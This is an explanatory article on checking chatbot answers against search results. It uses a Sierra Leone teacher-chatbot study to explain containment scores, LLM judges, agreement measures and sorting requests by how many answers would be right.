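# Checking chatbot answers against search results: when a match shows an answer is right, and what to do when many answers would be good

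## What it means to check an answer against search results

A common way to check a chatbot's answer is to enter the same request into a search engine and see whether the pages it finds contain the answer's main ideas. How much this check can show depends heavily on the request. "What is a noun?" and "Please tell us a story for class one kids", which teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a WhatsApp chatbot, are close to the two extremes. Both requests come from the records that Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) used in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* to compare the chatbot with Google.

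A single-answer request has one correct answer, or one set of facts that any correct answer must contain. "What is a noun?" is an example, because every correct answer contains roughly the same fact, that a noun is a word naming a person, place, thing or idea. Dictionaries and grammar sites give that definition, so a teacher has some reason to trust a chatbot's answer that matches them and a reason to look again at one that differs.

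For the story, the chatbot wrote about a girl named Lily who goes into the forest with her friends and finds a treasure chest with a magical book inside. Google returned a page of moral stories for children. A language model then rated how many of the story's main ideas appeared on that page, on a scale from 1 to 10, and gave it a 2. This kind of rating is called a containment score, and here it doesn't show whether the story is any good. If the search had found a page about Lily and the magical book, the score would have been high, and the teacher might have suspected copying. A request like this is open-ended, meaning that very many different answers would satisfy it.

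Many classroom requests combine a factual question with an open-ended one. A training brochure for the same teachers suggested asking for a simple explanation of the water cycle and five cheap activities for teaching it. The explanation can be right or wrong, but there are many possible activities.

### Where the answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is a statistical model of text. Its developers first fit the model to a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it towards replies that get high ratings from people or automatic tests (post-training). The chatbot produces each reply piece by piece, adding a probable continuation each time. It doesn't look anything up unless the developer has added a search tool.

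*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, or fluent falsehoods, to both stages of training. Some facts, such as most spellings, follow a pattern that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. For such arbitrary facts, the paper shows that the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The definition of a noun is near the opposite extreme, because many schoolbooks repeat it.

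Post-training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which also encourages guessing. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

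Fluency doesn't help readers tell these apart. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops that Illingworth had co-written. Claude wrote that the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had not looked at memory. Illingworth caught the error only by knowing the paper.

Many chatbots can search the web before answering. The model receives the text of the pages along with the request and writes from both. This can greatly reduce errors. In charts from August 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported that its model o3 had a hallucination rate of 24.2% on one factual test without browsing and 5.7% with it. But a user cannot assume that a search took place, or that it helped. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*,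 sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. On the prompts where each model had chosen to search, searching raised the factuality scores of three models and slightly lowered Claude's. In answers that drew on a search, at least 15% to 20% of the statements were not supported by any page the chatbot had found, and those statements scored worst for factuality.

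If a chatbot answered from its training alone, a search gives the tester text that the model did not have in front of it. But if the chatbot searched before answering, the tester may retrieve the same pages it used, and a match then shows mainly that the chatbot copied them accurately.

### Supported, correct and useful

A teacher who asks whether an answer is "right" may mean any of three things, and a search can directly check only one of them.

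A source is a page or document that a tester retrieves for a request and uses to check the answer. A claim is a statement in the answer that can be checked on its own. For example, "nouns name things, and proper nouns take a capital letter" contains two claims. A claim is *supported* if a given source backs it, even if the source is wrong, and *correct* if it is true, even if no one has found a source for it. Whether an answer is *useful* depends on the pupils' age, their language and the materials their school has.

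A search result can support a false claim. One answer from the Sierra Leone chatbot called the Dead Sea the saltiest body of water on Earth. It isn't, but any travel page that repeats the claim would support it. The same risk applies to false claims about current topics. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online at the time and got misinformation from more than one, even after it had published articles on those claims. Many matching pages don't establish that a claim is true if they all copied it from one place. Agreement is stronger evidence when the sources are independent, meaning that their errors don't come from each other or from a common origin.

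A claim can also be true when the search results don't support it. When a teacher in Sierra Leone asked about "effect", one of the results was a page about "affect". That page would not have supported even a good answer, because the search had matched the wrong word.

A claim can also be true but useless to the person reading it. For example, linguists would accept that a noun is a word that can head a phrase serving as the subject of a verb, but that definition wouldn't help a child in the first year of primary school understand what a noun is.

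Measurements also show that one of these qualities can improve while others get worse. Amani and colleagues scored answers separately for factuality, completeness and relevance, each on a scale up to 5. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web, its completeness rose from 3.30 to 3.47, while its factuality fell from 3.41 to 3.29 and its relevance from 3.85 to 3.72. A single overall grade would have hidden these opposite changes. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026), in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, made a similar distinction when they tested a tutor that answers from assigned course materials. They asked whether the system had found the intended passage, whether the passage supported the answer, and whether the exchange was useful to the student. They separated these questions because a tutor can give a valid link to a textbook passage and still misinterpret the passage.

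### Two directions of comparison

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about nouns by saying that nouns name people, places and things, and that proper nouns take a capital letter. The tester finds a grammar page that covers both claims and adds eight more facts on topics such as plurals and collective nouns.

The source supports both of the answer's claims, but the answer covers only two of the source's ten facts. If the chatbot adds an invented claim, such as that every English noun forms its plural with -s, the source supports only two of the answer's three claims, while the answer still covers two of the ten facts. Researchers call the share of the answer that the source supports precision, and checking it exposes additions. They call the share of the source that the answer covers recall, and checking it exposes omissions.

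The containment score measures how much of the answer is in the source. This suits short replies to broad questions, because even an excellent reply would leave out most of a web page. In the Sierra Leone data, the average chatbot answer was 156 words long and the average search result was 3,311. To check for omissions, the tester must first pick out the facts in the sources that a good answer should contain, which are called nuggets. For "What is a noun?", the nuggets would surely include the definition of a noun as a naming word, but probably not the behaviour of collective nouns if the answer is for a young class.

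### Judges, and how far to trust them

To check an answer against search results, a person or a program has to decide whether an idea in one text appears in another. Simple software does this badly. Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *A-VERT*, note that a character-by-character comparison rejects "The answer to this question is A" when the expected answer is "A". Counting shared words can lead to the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong answer, because a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. Automatic similarity scores can also understate real differences. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the gaps in fidelity that human raters saw between models were up to 28 times as large as the gaps in such scores.

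Testers therefore often turn to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge receives the request, the answer, usually a source, and instructions, which may include a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria. Aguirre and colleagues cite early work in which GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The same work found that judges tended to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions, and might favour models from their own family. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that giving judges web search results improved their detection of false statements, most of all for weaker models, but a weak model with search could still do worse than a strong one without it.

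Because the judge can also make mistakes, careful testers have people grade a sample of the same answers and then measure how closely their grades match the judge's. Two measures are common in this field.

When answers are given scores, rank correlation (usually Spearman's) is a suitable measure of agreement. It compares the order in which two raters place the answers. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the exact reverse. If a teacher ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the correlation is 0.8. The measure ignores the level of the scores, so a judge that marked every answer two points too low would still get a perfect 1. This is a serious problem if the scores are used to apply a pass mark, though not if they are only used to compare chatbots.

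Cohen's kappa suits labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". It discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two raters each label 90 of 100 answers correct, and they give the same label to 86 of the 100. Two raters labeling at random in those proportions would agree on 82 on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

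Plain percentages of agreement can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Amani and colleagues report that their judge came within one point of the human score 67% to 77% of the time, on a scale with a maximum of 5. A judge that gave every answer a 3 would come within one point whenever the human score was 2, 3 or 4.

### Who runs these checks

Developers run these checks at scale, before and after a release. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a grading model with web access checked for factual errors in answers to prompts the company picked because they were likely to cause trouble. OpenAI reported both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. These figures can differ widely. If ten answers make ten claims each, and five of the answers contain one false claim each, the error rate is 5% by claim and 50% by answer. A school comparing products needs to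 know which rate it is reading.

School authorities and universities want to know whether a particular tool is good enough for their own courses. At the University of Lethbridge in Canada, Shapiro and Lindemann used their business school's own materials to compare several models for its tutor. One candidate corrected some mistakes but introduced new ones, so they kept the model they had. Researchers such as Björkegren and colleagues ask more general questions and can pay for methods that schools rarely can afford, such as having a panel of outside teachers grade answers without knowing whether a chatbot or a website produced them.

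Teachers and students mostly check one answer at a time, with no judge and no statistics. Illingworth's routine is to ask for the original source every time, which takes about two minutes. Some schools have begun to teach children to doubt chatbots' answers. In many schools, AI literacy means helping pupils see chatbots' flaws, according to *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

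## A worked case: a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone

In a survey of teachers in Sierra Leone that Björkegren and colleagues report, 91% used WhatsApp every day, but only 25% used web search for their teaching at least once a month. The researchers wanted to know whether a chatbot on WhatsApp could give teachers the help they weren't getting from web search, which depended partly on what teachers would use it for. The chatbot would serve as a search engine if they asked mostly for facts, but they might also ask for something a search engine can't provide, such as new stories with local characters.

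The researchers compared the chatbot's answers with Google search results to tell these uses apart. They took high overlap as a sign that teachers were retrieving existing information, and low overlap as a sign that the chatbot was creating something new. They recruited human raters to measure accuracy rather than relying on overlap.

### The chatbot and its users

Fab Inc., a London firm that advises Sierra Leone's education ministry, built the chatbot, theTeacher.AI, which appeared in WhatsApp as an ordinary contact. The software passed each teacher's message to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with the recent conversation and a set of standing instructions. The instructions were to answer only questions about primary and secondary education, use short and simple language, and remember that many teachers lack technology. The team chose WhatsApp because it works better on a weak connection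 than a website or a separate app and uses less data, according to its workshop paper, *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (2023).

The chatbot did not search the web, so it could not have copied its answers from Google's results. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo was probably trained on some of the same sites and could have picked up their errors.

Teachers sent the chatbot 40,350 requests over 17 months between April 2023 and October 2024. The median teacher sent 33 requests, while each of the most active tenth sent more than 220, so that tenth accounts for at least a quarter of all requests. Any percentage of requests in the study therefore gives more weight to what the most active teachers asked.

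Björkegren and colleagues counted 469 teachers in the first version of their paper, from February 2025, but the abstract of the third version gives 529. Both numbers appear in a footnote that traces how the sample shrank. The full records held 1,038 users. Removing people who were not teachers or head teachers, who used foreign phone numbers or who worked in other kinds of school left 762, of whom 529 had started on a known training date. Sixty of the 529 never successfully sent a request after their training day, which leaves 469. So the larger number appears to count everyone who received the chatbot on a known date, and the smaller one only those who went on to use it. The difference doesn't affect the overlap results, which are percentages of requests and search results.

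### From a request to a score

The researchers first had to divide each teacher's messages into conversations, because WhatsApp has no button for starting a new one. A language model decided whether each message continued the previous topic, and a gap of more than 48 hours always started a new conversation. By this method, 66% of messages opened a new conversation. When a person checked the divisions for 25 users, about 92% were right.

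The researchers sent only the first request in each conversation to Google. The chatbot could interpret a follow-up such as "Continue with the lesson plan" because it had the earlier messages, which a search engine would have lacked. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out teachers' later requests for corrections, examples or simpler wording. The researchers also removed greetings and thanks, then drew a random 12.5% of what remained.

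They sent these requests to google.com.sl, the local version of Google, through an internet address in Freetown and with a browser that imitated a cheap Android phone. They took the top five ordinary results from each page, ignoring videos, images and shopping links. This produced 13,206 results, which at five per request implies roughly 2,640 requests.

They could not use about 23% of these results: 1.4% led to YouTube videos, 4.4% led to sites that often require a login or payment, and 17.3% failed to download properly. That left fewer than four usable results per request on average. The losses were not random, because the excluded sites included Study.com and Brainly, which have answers to the kind of homework question that teachers were asking. Some good matches were probably lost as a result.

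Software then extracted the main text of each page. If the text was longer than 2,000 characters (a few hundred words), as most were, a language model summarised it. The model was told to give the document's most important points, but its instructions did not include the teacher's request. The summary could therefore omit the chatbot's main idea even when the page discussed it at length, which would lower the score for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

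Finally, GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. Its instructions were to identify the main ideas in the answer, explain in one sentence which of them the page contained, and give a containment score on this scale:

| Score | How many of the answer's main ideas the source contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2–3 | A few |
| 4–5 | Some |
| 6–7 | Most |
| 8–9 | Nearly all |
| 10 | All |

The judge could add an "S" to any score below 10 to mark it as strong for its number. A 1S, for example, meant that the page contained very few of the ideas but more than none. The judge was not asked to check whether the ideas were true. Later sections compare this method with others that examine an answer claim by claim.

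In a separate step, a language model sorted the requests by how many answers they would allow. It saw only the request, and it chose among five categories, each with real requests as examples:

| Category | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|
| 1 answer | "What is a verb" |
| 2–10 answers | "Help me with the steps of writing a letter" |
| 11–500 answers | "How to teach a large classroom?" |
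| 501 to infinitely many answers | A story for class six with animals as the main characters |
| Uncertain | "Please assist me with this topic" |

The boundaries between the categories are hard to apply, even in the examples. "What is a noun" is in the first category, but "What is a fraction? for grade 6 primary" is in the second. A request about how members benefit from groups is in both the second and the third. The first category also includes a question about Sierra Leone's educational policies, though two well-informed people could answer it quite differently.

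### How much overlap there was

The judge gave 46% of the search results a score of 6 or more, meaning they contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's answer. For 74% of requests, at least one of the top five results reached that level. The sorting model rated 48% of requests as single-answer. The researchers concluded that teachers were mostly using the chatbot to retrieve information, based on these figures and a separate classification in which 69% of conversations were about facts and concepts.

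The 74% is higher than the 46% partly because each request had several chances to match. If matches had been spread at random across the requests, roughly 90% of requests would have had at least one, even allowing for the missing pages. The actual figure is lower because matches cluster, with some requests matching several pages and others matching none. Reporting only the best score out of five hides this difference, because a definition that every dictionary confirms counts the same as an answer that one page happens to share.

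Scores were higher for single-answer requests. Among requests with many possible answers, the researchers found a cluster of scores at 1, meaning that even the best search result contained none of the chatbot's ideas. This is to be expected for stories, and it is the study's clearest evidence that a low score can come from the type of request rather than a fault in the answer.

Requests with many possible answers could still have a matching page. Single-answer requests made up 48% of the total, and even if every one of them had a matching page, another 26% of requests must have had one too, which is half of the requests not rated single-answer. So a tester can't assume from a high or low score that a request was factual or creative.

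The researchers give three examples that help to explain why.

The first request was "The history of basketball". The chatbot wrote that James Naismith, a Canadian physical education instructor, invented the game in the United States in December 1891, and that the first game used a soccer ball and two peach baskets. It then described the sport's spread through schools and professional leagues. A short history on a basketball podcast's website scored 7.5. The sorting model put the request in the 11–500 category, on the grounds that a history could focus on many different events and people. It could, but any decent history would still have to name Naismith and get the date about right, and a source can confirm or contradict both. The score doesn't show whether this page did, because a 7.5 means that most of the ideas were there, and the date could be among those that weren't.

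The second request was "How to teach fraction for class six children in Sierra Leone age 11years". The chatbot suggested fraction circles, everyday examples such as sharing a cake, and cutting fruit into equal parts. One search result was an authoritative local source, a book of Primary 6 mathematics lesson plans from Sierra Leone's education ministry. It scored 5. The book is 50,352 words long, so the judge saw only a summary. The score may be 5 because the ministry recommends other methods, or because the book contains the chatbot's suggestions and the summary left them out. Neither explanation would make cutting up fruit a bad way to teach fractions.

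The third was the request for a class one story, for which the tale of Lily scored 2. The sorting model classified the request as allowing an infinite number of creative responses, so a score of 2 is not surprising.

The overlap figures also depend on what Google returned. Only 2.2% of the results came from Sierra Leonean sites. The most common source was Wikipedia, with about 5% of results, followed by the Indian tutoring company Byju's, the Merriam-Webster dictionary and Quora, a public question-and-answer site. The judge's instructions didn't distinguish between sources, so agreement with an anonymous Quora answer counted as much as agreement with a dictionary. A correct answer about something specific to Sierra Leone could easily score low, because few of the pages were about the country.

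### How far the judge agreed with people

To check the containment scores, the researchers had a person score 25 randomly chosen pairs of answers and search results. The rank correlation between the person's scores and the judge's was 0.70. (In slides on the study, Björkegren and colleagues give a correlation of 0.64.) With so few pairs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.85. The judge clearly ranked matches better than chance, but it is hard to say by how much.

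Individual scores were less reliable, with the judge and the person differing by 2.06 points on average. The line between "some" and "most" of the answer falls between 5 and 6, so a human reader could easily have moved the ministry's score from "some" to "most" by giving it a 7 instead of a 5. Such errors partly cancel out in percentages over thousands of results, and the finding that about half of the pages contained most of the answer is probably roughly right. But a score that is typically off by two points isn't much help to a teacher deciding whether to trust one answer.

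One possible cause of error is a worked example in the judge's instructions, about the question "What is the Bible?". The example's explanation lists five main ideas in the chatbot's answer: the Bible's structure, its place in Western culture, its use in services, its moral teachings and its historical narratives. It marks the moral teachings as present in the web text, and structure, history and cultural influence as missing. On the scale above, one idea out of five should earn a 2 or a 3, but the example gives an 8S, which is in the band for sources that contain nearly all of the ideas.

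A judge that copied this example would give weak matches far too much credit. The 25 pairs do not show this, since the judge scored 0.58 points lower than the person on average. But the errors were large and the sample was small, so the judge's true average error could be anything from about 1.7 points too low to half a point too high. Two faults may also have offset each other, with the example raising scores and the summaries, which the human rater did not have to rely on, lowering them. Anyone who reuses these instructions should correct the example first and then score a larger sample by hand.

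To check the sorting of requests, two people sorted 59 of them (the percentages fit 60 slightly better). With four categories, the two people agreed on only 51.7% of the requests, and the model agreed with one of them on 43%. With only two categories, one answer or more than one, the two people agreed on 86.7%, and the model agreed with that person on 76.7%.

These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. If each rater calls about half of the requests single-answer, kappa would be about 0.73 for the two people and 0.53 for the person and the model. The simple division is therefore usable, but the finer one is not reliable even when people do it. The 48% is a fair estimate of the overall share if the model's mistakes are about equally common in both directions. But the model labelled nearly one request in four differently from the person, so a school that used its labels to decide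 which answers to check would make questionable decisions about that often.

### Whether the answers were right

To assess accuracy and usefulness, the researchers recruited 25 teachers from around the world through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. They drew 100 requests at random and gave each teacher ten. With each request, the teacher saw one response, either the chatbot's answer (two times out of three) or the text of one of the top five search results. The researchers didn't tell the teachers where the responses came from. They let them consult books or the web but asked them not to use a chatbot.

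Before starting, each teacher had to rate two practice responses: an irrelevant one about teaching fractions and a plausible one about Napoleon that was full of falsehoods. Apart from the first few participants, only teachers who noticed the problems could continue. Schools that ask staff to grade answers could copy this sensible precaution.

On five-point scales, the teachers rated the chatbot's answers 1.23 points higher for relevance and 1.12 points higher for helpfulness than the search results. They reported inaccurate or invented information in 10% of the chatbot's answers and 31% of the search results. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.023), but it is based on only around 140 ratings of chatbot answers and 70 of search results, because the researchers discarded the first four participants' responses to this question after its heading proved confusing.

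The 31% is not an error rate for the web, because while some teachers said a page made unfounded claims, others marked pages down for being incomplete or irrelevant. They also judged one page picked at random from the top five, whereas someone using a search engine would normally skip a poor result and open another. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that comparing several pages is difficult on a small screen with a slow connection.

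The 10% is also not an error rate for the chatbot. A teacher can miss a false statement that sounds right, or object to a true one, and on average fewer than two teachers saw each answer. The researchers confirmed at least three errors among the 100 answers, and they may have missed others or been unable to verify them. Besides the claim about the Dead Sea, one answer stated that English has no two-letter words and then listed some, and another told a teacher that a working Excel formula was wrong.

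These errors show that a containment score has little to do with accuracy. A careful reader would catch the error about two-letter words without any source, because the answer contradicts itself. The quickest way to check the formula is to type it into a spreadsheet. Only the Dead Sea claim calls for a search, and a containment score could still miss that error. If a page contains four of an answer's five main ideas, it scores about 8, but the fifth idea may be the false one.

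The study had the data to test how often this happens. The 100 requests had both containment scores and teachers' ratings, so the researchers could have checked whether high-scoring answers were more often correct, and whether the link was stronger for single-answer requests. They report no such comparison, understandably, since they were asking a different question. The study therefore doesn't show how much more a teacher should trust an answer that scores 8 than one that scores 3.

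The results on quality also come from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers describe the study as a lower bound on what such chatbots can do, and GPT-4o-mini, which later replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo in the chatbot, answered all three of the faulty requests correctly. Two of the paper's six authors hold shares in Fab Inc., although the team at Columbia University carried out the analysis and reports no competing interests. None of the figures measure whether pupils learned more. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* covers a later trial that examined this question, using Gemini with more than 1,700 Sierra Leonean students.

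Björkegren and colleagues think the chatbot did well on correctness because teachers mostly asked for basic, widely known information, on which models make fewer mistakes. The teachers seem to have trusted it. In the survey, 72% gave trustworthiness as a reason for using it instead of search. The researchers warn that a single confident answer can mislead people who have no other source to check it against, and checking was expensive for these teachers. The average chatbot answer used 0.8 kilobytes of mobile data, while the average search result used about 2,500. A teacher who opened five results to check one answer would have downloaded about 12.5 megabytes, more than 15,000 times as much data as the answer used.

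## Sorting requests by how many answers would be right

A school that wants to know whether a chatbot's answers are right should sort the requests by how many answers would be right before comparing any answers with a source. Even good stories usually get low containment scores, so a tester who hasn't sorted the requests can't tell which low scores to act on.

Björkegren and colleagues sorted by the number of possible answers, into categories that even their human raters often disagreed about. Three labels are enough for a school, and two questions will assign them:

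1. Could two competent teachers give answers with different content and both be right? If not, the request is single-answer.
2. If they could, would both answers still have to get the same facts right? If so, the request is mixed. If not, it is open-ended.

"What is a noun?" is single-answer because teachers may word the definition differently, but the content is the same. A request for the history of basketball is mixed, because accounts can differ in emphasis but all need to include Naismith and the date. A request for a story for class one is open-ended.

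It is best to label a request before reading the answer, because chatbots often supply more than a teacher asked for. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026), a report on Colleague AI, an assistant for teachers, found that the assistant's replies consistently brought in teaching topics that teachers hadn't mentioned. If a teacher asks for a definition and gets a definition plus three classroom games, the request is still single-answer. Answers to open-ended requests still need to be checked for mistakes. A story set in Freetown has no required facts, but if it calls Freetown the capital of Liberia, someone should correct it.

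### Requests that are hard to place

Requests for definitions are harder to sort when the teacher specifies an audience. Björkegren and colleagues listed "What is a fraction? for grade 6 primary" as having 2 to 10 answers. The grade affects the wording and the examples, but every right answer explains that a fraction expresses equal parts of a whole. It is safer to classify the request as single-answer and judge separately whether the explanation suits the age group.

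Another teacher asked for three ways of teaching place value. This request is mixed because many methods would be good, such as bundling sticks or using a chart with columns for tens and ones, but every method has to treat the 3 in 34 as three tens. A web page that only recommends other methods doesn't count against the answer, but it might if it explains place value itself differently.

History requests can be harder to sort. The study gives "Who colonized Germany" as an example of a request with one answer, but no empire colonised modern Germany, which had colonies of its own. A good answer has to correct that mistake, even though the person asking didn't request a correction. One teacher might then mention Roman rule west of the Rhine and another the Allied occupation after 1945, so the request is mixed. Where historians disagree about causes, a tester can check the dates and events, and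 whether the answer presents one interpretation as settled.

For questions about local policy, the right answer also depends on the date and on who made the policy. An answer about Sierra Leone's educational policies may cover only some of them, but the ones it covers have to be in force. One teacher asked how to implement "the ten EducAid remediation strategies". EducAid is a non-profit school network that took part in the study. The researchers placed this request among those with 11 to 500 answers, and there probably are many ways to implement the strategies. But the ten strategies are a fixed list, and a tester needs EducAid's own document to check them.

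Some requests are too vague to sort. "Please assist me with this topic" may make sense after the previous message, so the tester should read that first. If that doesn't help and nobody can ask the teacher, it is better to exclude the request than to guess, and to report how many were excluded. Other requests are only badly spelled. The study classifies "I need numeracy part hole model" as uncertain, but a mathematics teacher would recognise the part-whole model, a diagram that shows how a number splits into smaller ones.

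### A lesson plan, taken apart

Suppose a teacher asks for a 40-minute lesson plan on the water cycle for class 5, with five activities that cost nothing. The answer has three kinds of content, and each needs its own check.

| Kind of content | In this lesson plan | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | Heat from the sun makes water evaporate; the vapour cools and condenses into cloud droplets; water falls as rain or snow, then runs off or soaks into the ground | Compare each fact with a textbook or another source |
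| Instructions | 40 minutes, class 5, five activities, no cost | Count the activities, add up the minutes, look at the materials |
| Free choices | Which activities, in what order, with a song or a drawing | Ask a teacher who knows the class |

A search helps check the plan's facts. The plan might say that clouds are made of water vapour, when they are made of droplets or ice crystals. It might also say that water evaporates only when it boils, but puddles dry without boiling. Good sources would show that both claims are wrong.

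A search is much less useful for checking the instructions, and it can mislead. A common classroom demonstration puts ice on a lid over warm water so that droplets form underneath. Many websites recommend it, so a plan that includes it could earn a high containment score. But only 6% of Sierra Leone's primary schools had electricity in 2020, according to figures that Björkegren and colleagues cite. A school without a freezer would have to buy the ice, which would break the teacher's instruction.

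Activities can also contain predictions. If the plan claims that a clear plastic bag tied over a leafy branch will collect water, the teacher can test this on a real branch.

An answer can address the user's request and still ignore the chatbot's instructions, so it makes sense to grade the two separately. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 middle school teachers set up their own classroom chatbots, each with a purpose and a list of rules. 24 of the chatbots responded adequately to what the user had written, but only 19 kept adequately to the teacher's rules and 16 to the stated purpose.

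### MinosEval: a different score for each type

*MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of whether sorting questions improves the scoring. Its method sorts questions into two groups and scores each group differently. The paper defines a factoid question as one that calls for explicit facts or narrowly limits what the answer can contain. A non-factoid question, such as a request for a joke, requires no key facts. Starting from a reference answer, which is a good answer that the tester already has, the method ranks several chatbots' answers by quality.

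GPT-4o does the sorting. For a factoid question, a language model then extracts key points from the reference answer, and a smaller model trained to compare statements estimates whether each chatbot's answer implies or contradicts each point:

score = average over the key points of (probability that the answer implies the point − probability that it contradicts it)

Suppose there are two key points. An answer clearly implies the first (0.9 − 0 = 0.9) and probably contradicts the second (0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5), so it scores 0.2. If it had left out the second point, it would have scored about 0.45. The containment score in the Sierra Leone study does not distinguish a missing idea from a contradicted one.

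For a non-factoid question, the language model writes five sample answers, from excellent to very poor. It then ranks all the chatbots' answers together, using the samples as a guide.

Fan and colleagues compared the resulting orders with human rankings on four collections of questions, and the table gives the rank correlations. The strongest competing method was usually a plain prompt asking a language model to rank all the answers at once.

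| Collection | Strongest competitor | MinosEval, sorted by GPT-4o | MinosEval, sorted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench (Chinese, 683 questions) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GaokaoBench (Chinese exams, 405) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| ANTIQUE (English, 500) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| TREC-DL-NF (English, 55) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

With automatic sorting, the method clearly beat the other methods on only one collection and lost on another. With human sorting, it came first on all four, though only narrowly on the last. Much of the benefit therefore depends on accurate labels. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' for 82% to 89% of questions with no examples, and for 91% to 98% with five. These rates are well above the 77% agreement in Sierra Leone, perhaps because test questions are tidier than WhatsApp messages.

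The researchers also tried skipping the sorting on AlignBench. Using ranking for every question gave a correlation of 0.54, barely worse than sorting automatically, but checking key points for every question gave only 0.30. These averages imply that ranking factoid questions instead of checking their key points lowers the correlation from 0.54 to about 0.46. Checking key points on non-factoid questions lowers it much more, from 0.60 to about 0.12, because their answers have no required facts to check.

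Two labels are too few, though, as some examples in GPT-4o's sorting instructions show. One asks for two lines of Tang dynasty poetry that mention Yangzhou, with the poet and title of each. Fan and colleagues label it non-factoid, and many lines would do, but they have to be real and credited to the right poets. They also label "How do i know if my gold fish is pregnant?" non-factoid, although goldfish lay eggs and never become pregnant. They label a question about the reason for the war in Iraq factoid, even though historians still argue about the answer. They acknowledge that some questions fit both groups and suggest combining the two scoring methods for them, which is also the purpose of the mixed label.

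People disagree about these labels too. The makers of the two English collections had classified all their questions as non-factoid. Fan and colleagues reclassified 96 of the 500 questions in ANTIQUE and 28 of the 55 in TREC-DL-NF as factoid, including "define visceral?" and a question about the electric charge of iron in a compound.

### What teachers and students ask for

The mix of requests varies a great deal, and it determines how much of a chatbot's work a search can check. In Sierra Leone, 69% of conversations were about facts and concepts, 11% about lesson planning and assessment, 5% about writing, and 2% about professional development and classroom management. The sorting model rated only 48% of requests as single-answer, so even if all of those were factual, about three in ten factual requests had more than one right answer.

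American teachers seem to ask for finished materials more often. Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, studied more than 150,000 messages that over 4,400 teachers sent to the SchoolAI platform in October 2024. Just over half were instructions to make something, such as a quiz or a lesson plan. Another 31% were requests for information or advice, and 15% only expressed a thought or feeling. But when the researchers grouped the messages by both purpose and topic, the largest group was questions about curriculum and content.

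These categories don't correspond directly to single-answer and open-ended requests, so the 31% is not an estimate of the single-answer share. A request to explain privatisation in 1990s Russia to a tenth-grade class counts as making something, but the facts in the explanation have to be right. A teacher who wants good ways to help students with multiple-choice history questions is asking for advice, and many answers would be good.

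Many conversations also serve several purposes at once. *Decoding Instructional Dialogue* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 140,000 messages on the Colleague AI platform and found that 79.7% of conversations concerned teaching practice and 76.1% involved creating or adapting content. At least 55.8% must have done both, which suggests that mixed requests are common.

In other studies, teachers use AI for work that a web search can hardly check. Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, looked at about 87,000 of the platform's heaviest users. The general chatbot accounted for about 18% of their conversations. The next most popular tools rewrite a text or give feedback on a student's writing. A rewritten text has to be compared with the teacher's original, which no search engine has. In Britain,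 Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* reports a Teacher Tapp survey in which 54% of teachers used AI for lesson planning, 50% for quizzes and 41% for letters to parents. Those are shares of teachers, so they don't show how many requests of each kind a school would see.

Anthropic (2025) found that 57% of about 74,000 conversations between university educators and Claude were about developing curricula, 13% about research and 7% about assessing students. These figures almost certainly understate the share of factual questions, because the company found educators by selecting conversations about tasks specific to their job, such as writing a syllabus. It notes that this method probably misses requests for help with a difficult concept.

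In the largest recent count for school students, Securly, a company that sells monitoring software to schools, analysed nearly 1.2 million student conversations from the winter of 2025–26. Where a district had set rules, 80% of conversations followed them, according to Education Week (2026). The count did not sort requests by how many answers would be right, and a student can keep to the rules while asking for a date, an essay plan or a poem. A school that wants to know its own mix will therefore have to sort a sample of its own requests.

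### What sorting mistakes cost

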